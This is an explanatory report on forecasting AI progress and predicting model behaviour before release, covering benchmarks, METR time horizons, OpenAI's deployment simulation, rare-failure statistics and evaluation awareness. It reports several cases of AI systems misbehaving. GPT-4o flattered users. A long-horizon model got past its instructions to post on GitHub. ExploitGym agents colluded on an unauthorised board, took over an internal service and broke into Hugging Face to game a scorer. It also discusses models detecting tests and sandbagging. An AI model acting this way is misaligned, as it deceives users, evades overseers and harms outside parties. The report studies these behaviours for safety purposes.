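The average of many benchmarks is easier to forecast than a single benchmark because the forecast errors partly cancel out. If forecasts for 40 benchmarks are each off by about 10 points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average will typically be off by 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends across dozens of benchmarks than on individual tasks. But the errors don't cancel out when one innovation improves most scores at once, as step-by-step reasoning did.

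### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

METR initially found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and other groups later estimated about four months. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the seven-month rate, the leading model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over three hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

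By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It published an update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

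A trend on test tasks may also not hold for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents still completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, although models had passed METR's 16-hour mark months earlier. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

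In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a 16-hour horizon on tasks with a clear test of success doesn't mean AI can work independently in a company for 16 hours. But OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months. His evidence is stronger against applying METR's trend to a different kind of task than against the trend itself.

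### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their predictions on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Across this question and three about benchmark scores, the superforecasters, who were skilled at forecasting elections and wars but knew less about AI, gave an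 average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%.

Forecasts about AI's forecasting ability came closer. The institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well language models predict real events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Longterm Wiki gives a linear extrapolation in which AI matches them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

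By July 2026 the institute thought the models had probably matched superforecasters, four months before the extrapolated date and well within the interval. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it cautions that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that they suggest parity rather than a lead. The extrapolation may have worked because the benchmark is an average over many questions, much like an index.

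Even AI specialists have recently underestimated how much progress would speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

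The estimate is hard to check. It relies on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, according to Globaia, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also includes three internal models stronger than any the public has seen, so people outside the company were extending the trend without seeing its latest points. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

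### Getting tests ready in time

So far, aggregates have mostly been easier to forecast than particular abilities, at least until the pace of progress changes. Test designers need only a forecast of the average to estimate how long a set of tasks will remain useful. Suppose the longest tasks in a new set are 16 times the current time horizon. The leading models will reach them after four doublings, which takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months but only 16 if it doubles every four. If building and checking the tasks takes a year, they will be useful for four months in the second case. Planners should therefore allow for a faster trend than they expect, since finishing a test early does little harm.

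The average is much less useful for deciding which dangerous ability to test for next. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, attacked the Firefox browser. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome. Epoch could not have predicted this difference from an overall score.

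Testers can get some warning by giving credit for partial progress, such as the number of steps towards a working attack that a model completes. As in the ten-token example, a model that is reliable at most of the steps may need only a modest improvement to complete them all. Testers can also keep the tasks that models currently fail for retesting, since Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. Epoch thinks better prompting or a stronger model might succeed against Chrome, so it would make sense to repeat that test on each new model, including versions still in training.

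Companies could make their forecasts easier to judge by registering them before a large training run. In 2023 OpenAI said it hoped that doing this for a range of abilities would become a common goal in the field. More recently, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the company published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure calculated directly from the loss, and proposed using perplexity to track the pace of progress. It would be a good early sign that models were improving faster than expected, but testers would still have to find out what the improvement allowed the models to do.

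## Do tests before release foretell behaviour after it?

Once a new model exists, its developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating from a trend. But testing is always much smaller in scale than public use. A popular model may receive more requests in a day than its testers sent in months. The test results predict its behaviour after release only if the testers' prompts resemble the public's requests and the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

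### What ordinary tests measure

Most safety tests use prompts that testers wrote or selected because they are likely to make a model misbehave. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure helps to compare Beam with other models, but how often Beam misbehaves in use also depends on how often people ask for something harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, and as hard to refuse as those in the test, Beam would fail to refuse or deflect a harmful request about once in every 90,000 requests. If one in 100 were harmful, this would happen about once in every 900.

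OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with the same models' behaviour in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but only 0.11% of its answers in ChatGPT contained disallowed sexual content.

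The sixty-fold gap matters because the two figures often didn't rise and fall together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the test, while the rate in ChatGPT fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. On extremism, all four models in the study had a perfect score in the test, but their rates of unsafe answers in ChatGPT ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

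Tests of ability can miss changes in behaviour too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Difficult prompts are still the better way to look for severe but rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends keeping them for that purpose and using another method to estimate how often more common failures will happen.

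### Replaying real conversations

The other method, deployment simulation, has an unreleased model answer real conversations from the past. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the product.
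3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

If 20 of 100,000 replies contain graphic violence, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation because longer exchanges didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

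Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their chats, and removed identifying details. They left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat.

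The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded every reply.

GPT-5.4 was the main test because the researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

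### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The fairest comparison with the older test, Challenging Prompts, covers nine kinds of harmful content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where its scores were all perfect and so couldn't indicate a direction. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

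The forecast rates were usually reasonable. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 60 times as often as it encouraged delusions. A forecaster who knew only which behaviours were usually common would also achieve a high correlation. Calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumed GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

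The results did not support the study's main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat this assumption. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

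| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method for now.

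The simulation did better where it mattered most, on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than the old rate for 8 of these 11 behaviours, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, this comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be wrong wherever the rate has changed a lot, and before release nobody knows where that will be.

Before release, a developer would know only which behaviours the simulation forecasts will change. By the published figures, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times for eight behaviours in GPT-5.4, and for four of them the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. A large forecast change was therefore a good reason to investigate a behaviour, but as an estimate it was as likely to mislead as to help.

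The simulation did better against rates derived from Challenging Prompts, beating them on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the results. They also found a typing error in the registered data, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it removed much of the simulation's apparent advantage over the old rates (p = 0.20 before the correction). Reporting both errors counts in the study's favour.

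### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after its release. Any remaining difference from its rates in real use had to come from the simulated conditions. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of older conversations.

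The largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If these had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected. Removing this error could still make some forecasts worse, because the two kinds of error sometimes pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the correction helped.

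Conversations also change while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new instructions to the model. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, instead of sampling from a longer period.

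A new model may also attract requests that nobody sent to the old one. People who know a chatbot can't run a business won't ask it to, so replaying old conversations won't show how a more capable model handles that request. The GPT-5 models in the study were similar enough for this to matter little, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities.

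The forecasts also depend on the grader. For many kinds of dishonesty, it reads the model's written reasoning to check whether the model knew that a statement was false. If future models reason less openly, the grader could miss the same misbehaviour both before and after release. The forecast rate would then match the measured rate, but both would be too low.

### Agents and their tools

Testers can easily replay a chatbot conversation, because each reply depends mostly on the conversation itself. An agent's work is harder to replay, because its next step may depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original run. Testers can't give an unreleased agent access to the real systems, because it might delete or leak something.

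Williams and colleagues tried replacing the tools with another language model, the simulator. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the coding agent Codex, and had GPT-5.5 take over from GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, the simulator wrote a plausible response. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

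A third model was then given a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but not yet that it can forecast behaviour. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study gives no rates from GPT-5.5's real use to check this against. The judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might detect differences that the judge missed.

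A plausible response can also hide the consequences of an action. If an agent deletes a customer record, a simulator can report that the deletion succeeded, but it can't show which other systems needed the record. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this limit in tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. The tests use invented responses for tools that would change something, so they don't cover lasting changes or side effects. Nubank uses simulation to catch faults such as failed tool calls early, and bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

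### Checks from outside the company

The study's researchers all work at OpenAI, which built the models, wrote the grading instructions and holds the conversations. They registered their forecasts and published their failures. But no outside group appears to have repeated the work, and none could repeat it exactly, because the conversations are private.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) look for a substitute that anyone could use. They use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

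Replaying the old conversations worked surprisingly well. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of cases, the replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. They revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the conversations dated from long before any model did this.

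The public data gave much worse predictions for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors on six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as on the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' data, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader, but this difference could be due to chance.

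Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether replies were misaligned. Their ranking nearly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They suggest that everyday faults may be a sign of more dangerous tendencies, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, though using an older OpenAI model as the judge gave nearly the same order.

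Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts behaviour in use. Checking whether tests predict how other companies' models behave would require those companies to publish forecasts and then the real rates, as OpenAI did. In a forum post introducing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers argue that safety tests in general should become "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

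### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

The behaviours in OpenAI's study were uncommon, but most were common enough to count. A much rarer failure could be more serious and never appear in the sample. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000). Testers would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

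The same formula shows how much testers can conclude from a perfect result. Suppose they see no failures in n trials. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million conversations without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million. A service that handled a billion conversations a day could still have about 3,000 failures a day within that bound.

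This bound holds only if the sample resembles real use and the grader catches every failure. If the grader caught only half of the failures, the bound would double to about 6/n. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Similar reasoning applies to new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds. They conclude that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of this size on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of such samples. But the conclusion holds only if the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective example, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's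 release.

Testers can estimate rarer failures by oversampling the conversations where they expect trouble and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons. A random sample of a million would include only about 1,000 conversations about weapons. If testers replayed 100,000 such conversations and 20 went wrong, the rate of these failures across all conversations would be 20/100,000 × 1/1,000, or two in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It would not help with failures on subjects that nobody suspected.

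### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that gets a refusal today might get dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. It is more informative than a single answer, which only shows whether the model failed that time.

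Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. They extend the line to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a larger set. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

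For example, suppose the line gives the worst prompt in 100 a one-in-10,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions, and the worst in 1,000 a one-in-1,000 chance. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for the worst prompt in 10,000, or a chance of about one in 180. Multiplying once more gives 3.9 for the worst in 100,000, or about one in 50. Testers could therefore detect a serious weakness even if every answer they had seen was a refusal.

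Many small chances can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Researchers can also use the fitted line to estimate this total risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

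To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, though a model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

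The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, while real services handle billions of requests. The sample and the larger set came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when one fails, which the method doesn't account for. This evidence also comes largely from a developer, since most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested Anthropic's models.

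Testers could combine the two methods by replaying conversations to get realistic prompts, then having the model answer the most worrying ones many times to see how close it came to failing. This would take much more computing than a single answer to each prompt, but testers could stop early on prompts that show no sign of trouble.

### Recognising a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. But a model might recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently.

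Early examples of models recognising tests came from Anthropic's models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus commented, without being asked, that an information-finding task looked like a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out the exact purpose of tests of its alignment. Needham and colleagues then studied this ability systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asking leading models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models did substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

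Williams and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.2. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, and mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The conversations it mislabelled were mainly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

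A detector this good could help a model misbehave without getting caught. If one transcript in 1,000 were a test, at most about one in 86,000 of those GPT-5.2 labelled as real would be a test. A model that misbehaved only in conversations it labelled as real would therefore almost never misbehave during tests. Deployment simulation makes such evasion much harder, because GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

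Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during a task. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test. In real use, the rate was 0.018%. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how others would oversee or score its work, gave 62% to 76% in those tests and 0.12% in real use. On both measures, the rate in the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

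Models can suspect they are being tested even when the test is realistic. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Such errors and changes also happen in real use, so a simulation that leaves them out can make models less suspicious than they would be in real use.

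Training can increase a model's awareness of being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied published versions of the Olmo 3 models from successive training stages. The ability was already present after the first stage, when the model had only learned to predict text. It increased when the developers trained the model on examples of good answers, then stayed about the same.

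Heidari and colleagues measured test recognition inside six open-weight models by looking for a pattern in their internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones. In every model, the best pattern had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. At least 94% of the models' replies contained no sign that they were aware of a test. Whether a model mentioned a test on a given prompt was almost unrelated to the strength of the internal pattern.

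*System cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, typically give the rate at which a leading model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, this rate understates how often it recognises tests. The internal measure is also uncertain, because Heidari and colleagues took their real prompts from WildChat and their test prompts from benchmarks on mathematics and honesty. The pattern may partly reflect differences in subject or style.

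### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, so how often models recognise tests doesn't alone show that test results are misleading.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 43% when its reasoning mentioned that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it mentioned that the user was testing its safety.

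Part of the gap may come from the requests themselves, since an unusually blatant one might cause both suspicion and refusal. Giving each request equal weight reduces the gap between no suspicion and suspicion of a safety test from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore also ran an experiment in which they took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a suspicion and had the model continue from there. The refusal rate was about 22 percentage points higher when the new sentence was about a test of the model's ability to refuse than when it was about a test of its ability to follow complex instructions.

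So a model's beliefs about a test can change its answer. But the experiment compares two kinds of suspicion, and doesn't measure how much safer a suspicious model is than one that believes it is talking to a real user. It also used mainly one model, and the researchers chose the requests that aroused the most suspicion.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

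Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. It sometimes added them without mentioning a test. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it arises in models without that training.

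Models could also hide their abilities. Bengio and colleagues call it *sandbagging* when a model performs worse in a test than elsewhere, and researchers have observed this in experiments. Tests would then make a model look better behaved and less capable of dangerous things than it is.

In some safety tests, developers have tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internals, so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. Zhuang and Aranguri cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as examples. They warn against judging these adjustments by how often the model suspects a test overall, because in their own experiments that total could fall while the kind of suspicion that leads to refusals fell much less.

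Uncertainty about the effect has already deprived developers of some evidence that outsiders might have provided. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. References to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

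## When tested systems did what their developers had not expected

Few developers publish both a forecast of a model's behaviour and the rates later observed, so most of what outsiders know about missed faults comes from incidents. To compare incidents, it helps to ask whether anyone tested for the behaviour, whether it appeared in tests, whether anyone estimated how often it would happen, and who noticed it first.

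### Behaviour that nobody had a test for

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected a fairly subtle change, but the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

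OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The automated tests looked good, and the few users in a trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the new version, and people often like flattery. The same problem had affected training, where OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

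OpenAI's update reached all users on a Friday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had responded by changing the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Replaying past conversations with the updated model before launch might have exposed the problem, since it appeared in ordinary chats, but only if the grader had counted flattery as a fault.

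In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying to get round it. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on required results to be posted on GitHub. After trying for about an hour, the model got past its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already used its method in their own entries.

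OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Staff noticed it because they were monitoring a small group of users, and they paused access. They then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of individual actions.

When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that, had it not timed out, would have stopped every process the model could stop. The company gives no rates from before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the model became, and replaying past sessions can't reveal new failures.

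OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks that followed. It published the report on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that agents in its own test environment had broken into another company's systems.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models, including an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It expected each agent to work alone and without internet access.

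OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's account, they downloaded four private code repositories.

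Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the scorer would accept. But they expected it to check how they had obtained those answers, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for a way around that check. By 13 July they had not found one. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

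The attack was hard to foresee partly because, unlike a strong chess program's moves, it rested on a mistake. Someone who knew the agents' exact goals would probably not have predicted the attack, and would have been wrong to expect it to succeed.

Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a missing file, and more notes followed. Around the end of that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff discovered that agents had gained control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

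Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Some staff knew about the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about it in early July. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The investigators from METR and Redwood examined little of what happened before the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period started on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later.

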